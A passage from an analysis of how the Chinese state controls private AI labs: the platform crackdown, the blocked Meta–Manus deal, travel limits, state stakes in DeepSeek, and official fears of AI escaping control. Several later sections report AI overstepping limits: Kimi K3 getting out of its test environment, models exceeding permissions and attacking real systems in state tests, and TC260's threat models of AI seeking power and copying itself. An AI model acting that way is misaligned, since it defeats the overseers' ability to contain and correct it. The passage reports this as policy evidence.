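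Job protection could also slow frontier development indirectly, by reducing what Chinese companies spend on AI. Suppose a lab earns 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers who use its models to replace workers. If job protection rules cut those customers' spending by a fifth, the lab would lose 3 percent of its revenue. If it then cut its training budget by 3 percent, and that budget would otherwise double every year, it would reach any given level of spending about 16 days late. Losing all of those customers would delay it by nearly three months.

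These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be smaller. A lab can offset lost revenue by selling more abroad or raising money from investors, and if it can't get more chips at any price, extra revenue won't buy it a larger training run. The effect could also be larger, because labs learn from how customers use their products. If a customer agrees, for example, a developer can use records of an insurance-claims agent's failures to train the next version. Robotaxis depend even more on this kind of experience, so Baidu may have lost some useful driving data as well as fares because of the Wuhan freeze.

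## State leverage over private AI firms since the platform crackdown

Job protection measures don't stop a lab from training a model, but officials can influence the lab by blocking its share listing, forbidding its sale to a foreign company, buying part of it, or refusing to let its founder leave the country. The Party showed how forcefully it could use such powers in the platform crackdown, its 2020–2022 campaign against China's large internet companies.

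### From Ant to Didi

The crackdown began with Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba that ran a payment app and arranged loans and investments. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, told a conference in Shanghai that China's state banks thought like pawnshops. Ten days later, and two days before Ant was due to make the largest stock market debut in history, the Shanghai Stock Exchange halted it. Other regulators then went after other companies:

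| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange halts Ant's share sale |
| December 2020 | The antitrust regulator announces an investigation of Alibaba |
| April 2021 | The regulator fines Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), a Chinese antitrust record |
| July 2021 | The CAC investigates the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its New York listing, and orders app stores to remove its app |
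| October 2021 | The antitrust regulator fines Meituan about $500 million |
| Early 2022 | The leadership signals that it is easing the campaign |
| July 2022 | The CAC fines Didi 8 billion yuan |

The fines were small compared with the stock market losses. The antitrust regulator announced the Alibaba investigation in one sentence on its website on Christmas Eve. The next day the company's shares fell by more than 13 percent, wiping out over $100 billion, the legal scholar Angela Zhang told Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*. That loss was more than 35 times the eventual fine. When the regulator announced the fine, the shares rose 7 percent, apparently because investors had feared worse.

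### Four explanations

Whether AI companies should expect similar treatment depends on why the Party cracked down on the platforms. Financial risk explains the Ant case best. According to *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2022), Ant earned almost 90 percent of its revenue from financial services but presented itself as a technology company. This helped it avoid rules meant for banks and gave it an estimated value of about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan's. The central bank would have had to handle the consequences of a collapse, and in 2018 the bank was already drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant. Ma's speech therefore can't explain the rules, though it may explain why officials acted so abruptly.

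But financial risk doesn't explain why regulators moved on to food delivery and ride-hailing. Zhang thinks the Ant affair persuaded the leadership that the whole sector had become too powerful. Alibaba and Tencent dominated the internet economy so thoroughly that most start-ups had to join one camp or the other. In December 2020 the Politburo made it a priority to prevent the "excessive expansion of capital".

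Some commentators suspected a factional fight within the leadership was behind the crackdown. Zhang instead attributes it to the way the Party governs (HKU Bulletin, 2022). The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* is also sceptical of explanations based on intrigue among top leaders.

The companies had also given regulators good reasons to intervene. Alibaba and Meituan pressed merchants not to use competing platforms, and a restaurant association accused Meituan of raising its commissions during the pandemic. American and European regulators were pursuing Google and Amazon at about the same time. But most of these problems were years old, so they don't explain the campaign's timing.

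Finally, the leadership may have wanted money and engineers to move from online shopping and games to chips and other "hard" technology. Zhang (2024) finds in *High Wire* that the crackdown pushed investors in that direction. This is weak evidence of the motive, because governments often welcome effects they didn't plan.

The crackdown probably began mainly because of financial risk and spread mainly because of worry about private power. AI labs don't lend money, so they have little to fear from concerns about financial risk. But the worry about private power would apply even more strongly to a company that built AGI, because it would have far more power than Alibaba ever had.

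### Why regulators do too little and then too much

Zhang mainly asks why Chinese regulation changes so suddenly. In her account, top leaders know too little about any one industry to regulate it themselves, so they delegate to agencies whose officials depend on them for promotion. When the leaders want an industry to grow, the agencies stay out of its way and don't tell the leaders about its problems. In its annual work report of May 2020, the government still promised a tolerant approach to internet platforms.

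The problems grow until they threaten stability and the leaders intervene. Every agency then wants to prove its loyalty, and courts do little to restrain any of them, so the agencies punish companies too harshly. The leaders reverse course once the damage becomes obvious to them, which took about 18 months in the platform crackdown.

Apart from censorship, AI companies seem to be in the lenient phase of the regulatory cycle. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang argues that regulators have been lax about AI to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. If she is right about the cycle, current leniency is a poor guide to how officials would behave after a serious accident. A new crackdown that lasted 18 months and halved the labs' rate of progress would put them another nine months behind, more than doubling the average gap with American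 models.

The next swing could be milder, because the government has started to write down what platforms may not do. Caixin Global (2026) describes a list of 49 prohibited practices that authorities have been testing on hotel and restaurant platforms since October 2025. Companies can read such a list in advance, so investors have less reason to panic than they did over a one-sentence announcement on Christmas Eve.

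### Investors and founders

Alibaba lost over 75 percent of its market value during the crackdown, and Zhang puts the total loss for Chinese technology companies at more than $1 trillion. She also says many investors left, entrepreneurs lost some of their drive, and Chinese technology giants fell further behind American ones just before the AI boom. If she is right, the crackdown weakened the companies best able to fund Chinese technology, even though it may have been partly meant to strengthen that technology.

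These totals probably overstate the effect of regulation, because pandemic lockdowns, the property crisis and American threats to delist Chinese companies hurt the same shares. Alibaba's one-day fall of 13 percent is better evidence, since little else about the company changed overnight. But share prices don't show how many founders gave up an idea or chose a safer one, and on that question Zhang relies mostly on her own judgement.

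A researcher could estimate the crackdown's effect on new companies by comparing the change in funding for Chinese internet start-ups after November 2020 with the change for similar start-ups in India. If funding fell much more in China, the crackdown would be a likely cause, although the researcher would have to allow for China's stricter lockdowns. Chinese chip start-ups would be a worse comparison group because some investors moved their money from internet companies to chips, so the difference would exaggerate how much investment China lost.

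### The levers that remain

After the campaign, officials kept most of the powers they had used in it, and they have since added to them:

| Lever | How it works |
|---|---|
| Small shareholdings | A state fund buys a tiny part of a company and gets a say on its board. In 2021 one bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. |
| Party cells | Party members inside a company meet, study policy and tell managers what the Party wants. |
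| Filing | The CAC can delay a public chatbot until it is satisfied with the answers. |
| State money and computing | State funds invest in companies, cities subsidise their computing, and public bodies buy their products. |
| Share listings | Regulators can halt a listing in China and demand a cybersecurity review before one abroad. |
| Foreign deals | The NDRC and the commerce ministry can stop a foreign company from taking control of a sensitive business. |
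| Travel | Officials can require staff to get permission before leaving the country. |

Officials have so many ways to pressure a company that they often don't need to give a formal order. A board seat is useful to the state even if its director never wins a vote, because the director learns the company's plans early enough for officials to object in private.

Since early 2025 the leadership has also tried to reassure private companies. That February, Xi met founders including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. In April China passed a law to promote the private economy, which promised businesses better protection of their rights. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took the law as a sign that the state was relaxing its control. But such a law protects companies from regulators only if courts enforce it, and Zhang thinks regulators rarely face strong judicial oversight. The government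 also kept its powers over foreign deals and travel, and used both on AI companies within about a year.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched the agent in March 2025, and that summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China. In December Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

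On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Officials reportedly barred Manus executives from leaving China during the review (The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. The order was one line long and didn't name Meta (ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

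The NDRC didn't explain its decision. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests four likely reasons in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026): Meta would have gained technology developed in China, data connected to China, and skilled staff, and the move to Singapore looked like an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. State television's explanation supports the last reason. It said the ban was aimed at companies that "bathe" before going abroad, meaning they try to wash off their Chinese origins.

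The rules give officials plenty of room to intervene. A foreign investor can have "control" with less than half the shares if it can materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full review can take 105 working days, or about five months, and officials can extend it. Founders who need money quickly may prefer a Chinese investor just to avoid the delay.

Meta gave up Manus in August. Tencent and two Chinese venture capital firms, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid, making Tencent the largest shareholder. A person familiar with the deal said regulators had led the change of ownership and that Tencent would still hold only a minority stake, according to *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026).

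The new owners may have bought Manus cheaply. 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026) reported that Manus had annual recurring revenue of about $100 million when Meta bought it and $400 million to $500 million by June. Meta therefore paid about 20 times revenue and sold at four or five times revenue, although its advertising system had contributed to the growth.

The government blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus to keep a successful AI company Chinese, which suggests that it is not afraid of AI companies. By October, Manus was back in China's market for AI agents (Yu, 2026, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*). But founders can no longer count on selling to an American company, and Bloomberg Law expected the decision to chill the AI sector (*China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus*, 2026). Some founders may now leave China before they have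 built anything there that officials could claim.

The United States has also restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Even if Beijing dropped its own review of these deals, many Chinese labs still couldn't raise money from American investors.

### Permission to travel

China has long controlled foreign travel by executives of state companies, nuclear scientists and some university researchers. In 2026 it extended these controls to private AI companies. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

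The travel restrictions on families fall short of a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect. New State Council rules that took effect on 15 September allow officials to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export or technology transfer rules in a way that could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. These rules don't obviously cover an executive's child going on holiday, so the restrictions on families may have some other legal basis, or none that officials have published.

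Travel controls could make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese labs' best people, but they could also make the labs less attractive to join. According to InternetUA's summary of the Bloomberg report, people with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

Suppose that each year the controls keep 10 senior researchers in China but lead 15 promising students to stay abroad. The labs would benefit at first, because they would keep experienced people and lose only beginners. A few years later, some of the missing students would have become senior researchers. These numbers are invented. Evidence from 2026 can't settle whether the losses will outweigh the gains, since most of the losses would come later.

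### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money for years, but in 2026 it raised two large funding rounds. In the second, which The Information reported in October, it raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. State investors provided 27 percent of that money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

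The government has obtained a say in DeepSeek for very little money. China's national AI fund invested one billion yuan in each round, slightly over 1 percent of the total, but in the first round it was the only outside investor to keep voting rights. The others had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years unless the company went public sooner.

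Angela Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang think the state uses such stakes to steer companies. In Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*, they compare the Chinese state to Apple, which sets rules for the apps on its phones but leaves other companies to write most of the apps. They expect the fund's stake in DeepSeek to tie the company more closely to Chinese chips. That would serve national self-reliance, but it could slow the company's next model if the chips are worse or harder to program.

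DeepSeek still wants Nvidia's chips despite the stake, and it doubled the size of its second funding round partly because they were becoming more expensive. While it was raising the money, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. At that price, the whole round would buy about 44,000 chips, while a buyer paying a fifth as much per chip could get about 220,000 for the same money. Chip prices therefore explain DeepSeek's shortage of computing power much better than state shareholders do.

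The funding also suggests that the crackdown no longer scares investors away from the best Chinese AI companies. Private investors invested billions of yuan in DeepSeek without getting voting rights. This is weaker evidence about ordinary start-ups, because DeepSeek is the country's most famous lab.

Liang has kept control of DeepSeek. He repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI, according to Jiang's (2026) *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The state invested anyway, so its officials apparently don't regard a private company's pursuit of AGI as a reason not to invest, much less as something to stop.

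### Whether the Party fears the labs

Most official actions towards AI companies in 2025 and 2026 were meant to keep technology and people in China or to direct companies towards national goals. None of them resembles the treatment of Ant. Officials have even let Tencent, a target of the earlier crackdown, grow more influential. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds and, with regulators' help, became the largest shareholder in Manus. If the leadership still worried mainly about private power, it would probably have chosen another buyer for Manus.

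The labs may not be powerful enough yet to worry the leadership. Ant was founded in 2014, and its payment app had 647 million monthly users by mid-2019, but the leadership didn't act against it until late 2020. Most of China's leading AI start-ups are younger than Ant was then and much less important to daily life. The Party's restraint so far is therefore only modest evidence of what it would do to a lab close to AGI.

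If the Party came to see DeepSeek as a rival, officials might force Liang to give up his voting control, split the lab into several companies or hand its models to a state-owned one. They could do any of this while still trying to build AGI themselves. The clearest sign that they feared AGI itself would be a forced restructuring that took chips and researchers from the lab without giving them to another lab working on AGI.

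An investigation that became public in September 2026 may provide an early test. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. A fine or new data rules would look like ordinary data-security enforcement, but if officials use the investigation to demand control of the companies, it will look much more like the start of the campaign against Ant.

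## Official fear of losing control of AI, and whether it slows development

Officials could use their powers over companies to stop a lab whose models had become dangerous. They fear that the Party's enemies will use AI against it, and they increasingly also talk about AI escaping human control. Fear of foreign hackers with powerful AI would give the government a reason to build its own, but fear of losing control of AI would give it a reason to slow down.

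### The State Security minister's six risks

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about the dangers of AI in the CAC's journal. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, and China Daily both summarise his list:

| Area | Chen's concern |
|---|---|
| Politics | Hostile forces use AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply |
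| Cybersecurity | AI makes it faster to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software |
| Espionage and data | Foreign agencies gather secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products |
| Technological development | Foreign restrictions keep advanced technology from China |
| Social governance | AI is developing faster than laws and ethical standards |
| Military affairs | Algorithms increasingly decide how accurate and effective strikes are |

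Chen put politics first, writing that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Most of his other concerns are also about how people use AI, or about foreigners withholding it. Neither summary mentions AI acting against its developers' wishes.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. He expects future cyberattacks to pit "AI versus AI". A country with much weaker models would probably lose such a contest, so this fear is a reason to develop AI faster. He therefore asked for more research into chips and software, and for a platform to monitor AI risks. In Cowhig's translation, Chen describes innovation as the "primary driving force" of AI policy and security as its "baseline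 requirement".

One of his requests could eventually restrain labs. He wants specific laws on AI soon, covering research and development as well as use. But such laws could protect model weights from foreign spies without limiting what a lab trains.

Chen's silence on runaway AI is only weak evidence of what the rest of the leadership thinks, because a spy chief can be expected to write about spies and hostile foreigners. But other observers have noticed the same emphasis. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argues that Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" is people using AI to tear society apart.

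### Three frameworks, three descriptions of the danger

The best record of the fear that AI will escape control is a series of safety frameworks by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The committee has published one each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Its description of the danger has become more urgent:

| Version | How TC260 describes losing control |
|---|---|
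| 1.0 (2024) | In the future AI might start "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans" |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" of models improving themselves, and people must watch whether it exceeds their control |

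TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control over AI last among its risks. The risk appears under "ethical risks", just after the danger that AI will change traditional views on employment and fertility. The first remedy the framework proposes for ethical risks is to filter training data and check outputs, which would do little to stop an AI trying to seize power.

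TC260 took loss of control more seriously in 2025. It added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its principles, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China Daily reported at the time that the committee had also raised the possibility that AI would become self-aware.

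The most important change in wording is in the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which treats recursive self-improvement as already under way, whereas earlier versions speculated about the future. The committee asks whether progress will outrun people's ability to predict and control its speed and direction.

The committee's priorities have changed much less. One principle in the 2024 version was to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the 2026 version still calls promoting innovation the first task, while giving development and security equal weight. A government could sincerely hold both aims, but a developer could read any of the three documents as permission to continue.

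The frameworks also aren't binding, and Martin describes version 3.0 as guidance rather than law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. The official launch notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the contributors included a CAC data centre, research institutes and companies. The frameworks are therefore good evidence that the specialists who advise regulators worry about losing control of AI, but weaker evidence that the Politburo does.

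### Agents and Xi's speech

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies asked developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it, according to The Straits Times. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. They listed "operational loss of control" among the dangers, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities.

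Operational loss of control can be as ordinary as an agent misunderstanding an instruction and deleting a company's customer records, with no attempt to seize power. A developer could meet much of the guidance by logging what the agent does, requiring approval for payments and providing a reliable way to stop it. None of this requires training a less capable model, and it could even help labs, because businesses are more likely to buy agents they can stop.

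TC260 issued a separate document that month on the ethics and safety of AI applications. World Internet Conference (2026) describes it as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so it is even less of a constraint than the agent guidelines.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi himself told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Since his words guide every official in China, the statement makes it safer for a regulator to propose restrictions. But he did not indicate which systems are too dangerous to build, so the head of a lab could agree with him and still start a larger training run.

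### The Qiushi essay

The most dramatic warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", is signed Qing Yuan, probably a pen name. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion", which might even threaten human survival.

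The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it follows passages on deepfakes of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan argues that all these risks cross borders, so no country can manage them alone. Much of the rest of the essay is about developing countries' lack of computing power and training data, and the harm done by countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

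The proposals are also milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants "red lines" and wants AI to remain under human control, but also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan proposes that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This suggests that Qing Yuan doesn't expect an intelligence explosion soon, because starting there would delay cooperation on more sensitive subjects.

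*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret it more cautiously, taking *zhineng baofa* to mean an "intelligence burst", or a period of very rapid progress, without the runaway self-improvement that English speakers associate with an intelligence explosion. The phrase is ambiguous because the usual Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" uses *baozha* instead of *baofa*. The ambiguity affects only how the danger might arise, since on either translation Qing Yuan says that AI could develop the wrong goals and threaten human survival.

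Readers could also take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, as jacquesthibs points out. The lack of any instruction to officials supports this reading. But Qiushi's website repeated the sentence about survival in a digest 11 days later. Its editors probably would not have done so if senior leaders had objected, so the idea is at least acceptable at the top of the Party.

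### Whose words count most

Political authority and practical effect are different things, and the statements rank differently on each:

| Statement | Whose view it represents | What it requires of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's July speech | The top leader's | Nothing specific |
| Chen's article | A minister's, on his own area of responsibility | Nothing |
| Qiushi essay | The Party's theory journal's | Nothing |
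| Agent guidelines | Several government agencies' | Better ways to detect and stop an agent's mistakes |
| Safety frameworks | Experts working under the CAC's guidance | Nothing binding |

Xi's remarks clearly carry the most political weight. Chen's article and the Qiushi essay are harder to rank, because Chen signed as a minister but was writing about his own ministry's concerns, while the Qiushi essay has institutional backing but no named official. The agent guidelines carry the least political weight, but they are the only statement on the list likely to change what engineers do.

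State newspapers rank lower still, and they can be inconsistent. In September, according to a Straits Times headline, the nationalist Party newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic. That same month it published a straightforward report, translated by Cowhig, on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Either article alone could give a reader the wrong idea of what Beijing thinks.

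### Looking for a brake

If fear of losing control were slowing frontier development, the government might limit the computing power used in training, require a licence for large training runs, order a pause or cancel a model. No such Chinese rule or order is publicly known. The CAC's filing process is the closest thing to a licence, but it doesn't cover models that a lab keeps for its own research.

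Filing doesn't test for loss of control either, because TC260 left its earlier advice on deceptive and self-copying models out of the current content standard. It did so while strengthening its warnings about runaway AI. The drafters may have thought a chatbot standard was the wrong place for the advice, but the omission is still some of the best evidence that fear of losing control hasn't yet influenced the rules that matter to companies.

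A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to write. Engineers often estimate the number of calculations needed to train a model as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club in Beijing, gives the parameter counts of three leading Chinese models. If each had trained on 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the totals would be:

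| Model | Parameters used per token | Estimated calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 8.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |

A limit of 10²⁵ calculations would have stopped Kimi K3 and allowed the other two. Officials could announce a limit of 10²⁶ now, but it would have affected none of the three and would make no difference until Chinese labs had far more chips. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. A government worried about self-improving AI would need to count that too.

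A cancelled model would be much harder to detect than a published limit, since the company might never mention it. But all three of these models are open-weight, and officials can't undo a release. If fear of uncontrollable AI were driving policy, open-weight releases would be an obvious first thing to restrict.

After British testers reported in August that Kimi K3 had got out of its test environment, Chinese officials made no known public response. In September, Zhou's essay praised the model for helping China close the gap with the United States. Zhou was equally pleased that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Chen described a similar ability as a threat when American models had it.

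### What the labs say they want

Leaders of Chinese labs talk about recursive self-improvement as a goal, even though TC260 singled it out for vigilance. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), has called it a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

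Other companies have similar ambitions. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs have discussed recursive self-improvement on earnings calls, though he considers himself an outlier in thinking they take it so seriously. Chinese researchers are also publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which would manage its own improvement without human help.

Some of this is advertising. "Fully self-training" could mean useful automation rather than an intelligence explosion: a model writes its own practice problems and marks the answers, while people still choose the design, buy the chips and decide when to stop.

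The openness is still informative because Chinese companies try carefully to anticipate what the government wants. Li's article on Tang appeared seven weeks after TC260 published framework 3.0. If labs had taken the framework as a hint to avoid self-improvement, their leaders would probably have become quieter about it. They seem to have understood the framework as a request to be careful, or not to have worried about it.

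Lab leaders are aware of the dangers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". But a lab can respond by doing more safety research while still training its next model on schedule.

### Suspicion of American calls to slow down

In September 2026, American warnings about AI provoked a backlash in China, where many commentators suspected American companies of trying to hold the country back. The nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网) ran a commentary titled *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", 2026). According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering".

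A proposal to slow AI development can serve American interests and still reduce a real danger, and dismissing the people who make it doesn't answer their argument. Suspicion of their motives is understandable, because the companies asking for a slower pace are ahead and a general slowdown could help them stay there. China would find a proposal to slow down especially hard to accept from a country that already restricts its access to chips.

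Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, raised a different objection: he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Taken literally, this is a poor reason to accelerate, since developers can learn about risks without experiencing them, but it helps explain why the danger can seem remote in China.

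### The talks with Trump

Xi and President Trump discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that in September they agreed to begin a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their agreed name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Thorbecke doubts that the channel will achieve much. Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Such a channel is also used only after something has gone wrong.

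Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

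According to jacquesthibs, China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The American side therefore announced more agreement than China did, even though Trump resisted international rules.

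Xi's position fits a fear of AGI better than Trump's does, but it is weak evidence of that fear, because Xi could call for coordination without giving anything up while Trump was rejecting global rules. An agreement to keep people involved in military decisions wouldn't slow AI labs, because it restricts how armies use AI and would still let labs train far more capable models.

### Why the warnings have not become limits

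The simplest explanation is that officials are sincerely worried but don't think the danger is close enough to justify stopping anyone. Hu Naying, a safety official at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, makes roughly this case in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026). The institute tested frontier models and found that some would exceed their permissions and attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu concludes that safety measures are falling behind what models can do, but that recent incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control. Some tests were run without the safeguards that ordinary products have. Hu thinks there is still time to act before the risks spread widely.

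Sheehan's account also fits this explanation. He told Thompson that Americans tend to interpret each new incident as a sign of whether AGI is near, while China's leaders consider the evidence without AGI in mind. When an American AI agent breaks into another company's computers, a Chinese official may treat it as a cybersecurity problem and respond by improving cybersecurity.

Because China trails the United States in AI, its officials have another reason to delay restricting Chinese labs. If the first dangerously capable model is likely to be American, holding back Chinese labs won't prevent it, and China can learn from what goes wrong. Chorzempa says Chinese labs already expect to borrow American solutions for alignment (making an AI's goals match people's) and security.

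Waiting is risky, though. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and TC260 took about 20 months to bring into force a national standard based on its February 2024 document on chatbots. If regulators took as long to write rules on self-improving AI after an American accident, Chinese labs could reach the same level about a year before the rules took effect. Officials could act much faster by ordering the labs to stop, as they did when they halted Ant's share sale, but they would first have to recognise the danger.

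A more cynical explanation is that the warnings are diplomacy. They make China look responsible and support its argument that the United States should stop restricting technology and work with other countries. The Qiushi essay fits this explanation well because it appeared three days before Xi met Trump, is about global governance, and promotes an international AI organisation that China has set up in Shanghai.

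Diplomacy explains the frameworks less well. Version 3.0 came out shortly before the September talks, and Thorbecke thinks its English text was clearly for Western audiences. But all three versions appeared between 9 and 15 September of their respective years, so the committee was probably following its usual schedule. The first two versions were also available in English, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the bilingual version 2.0. Hu wrote in Chinese for a domestic newspaper, so the article was probably not meant to impress Washington.

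Officials may also be preparing limits to impose later. Hu wants the government to manage risks during research and testing as well as after release, with stricter controls for models that are more capable or could do more harm. Hu would also require independent tests before highly autonomous models are released. Framework 3.0 has an appendix on grading AI risks that could become the basis for these controls, and the government is working on a broader AI law.

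The main obstacle is the lack of good enough tests. Hu admits that methods for evaluating dangerous abilities during research are still immature. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told state media outlet 央广网 that China also lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source software and the strength of models' safeguards (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). All three are easier to test than whether a model could run its own research programme. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies praised regulatory "sandboxes", which let companies experiment and make mistakes under supervision.

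Sincere worry among specialists, combined with early preparation, explains the record better than diplomacy alone. How far any limits would reach remains unclear. An independent test before release might delay the product without delaying training. Hu also wants the government to specify who is responsible for safety during high-risk training. If that became law, the head of a lab could be punished for an accident with a model the public had never used, and might hesitate to start training it.

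## Whether control gave way to catching up in AI regulation since 2022

Officials who want both control and fast progress sometimes have to choose between them, as they did in 2023. In April, a few months after ChatGPT had embarrassed China's AI industry, the CAC published strict draft rules for chatbots. The final rules it published in July were much softer.

### The shock of ChatGPT

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the following month OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough hadn't happened in China, which had adopted a national AI plan five years earlier.

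Many people in the Party had believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even overtaken it. Singer and Sheehan trace this confidence to facial recognition, where Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market. That success did not predict well how China would do in language models. The economy was weak and the white paper protests had just taken place, so it is hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the leadership's other worries.

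The CAC first responded by tightening control. It had recently written rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it took a similar approach to chatbots in the draft rules it published on 11 April 2023.

### What changed between April and July

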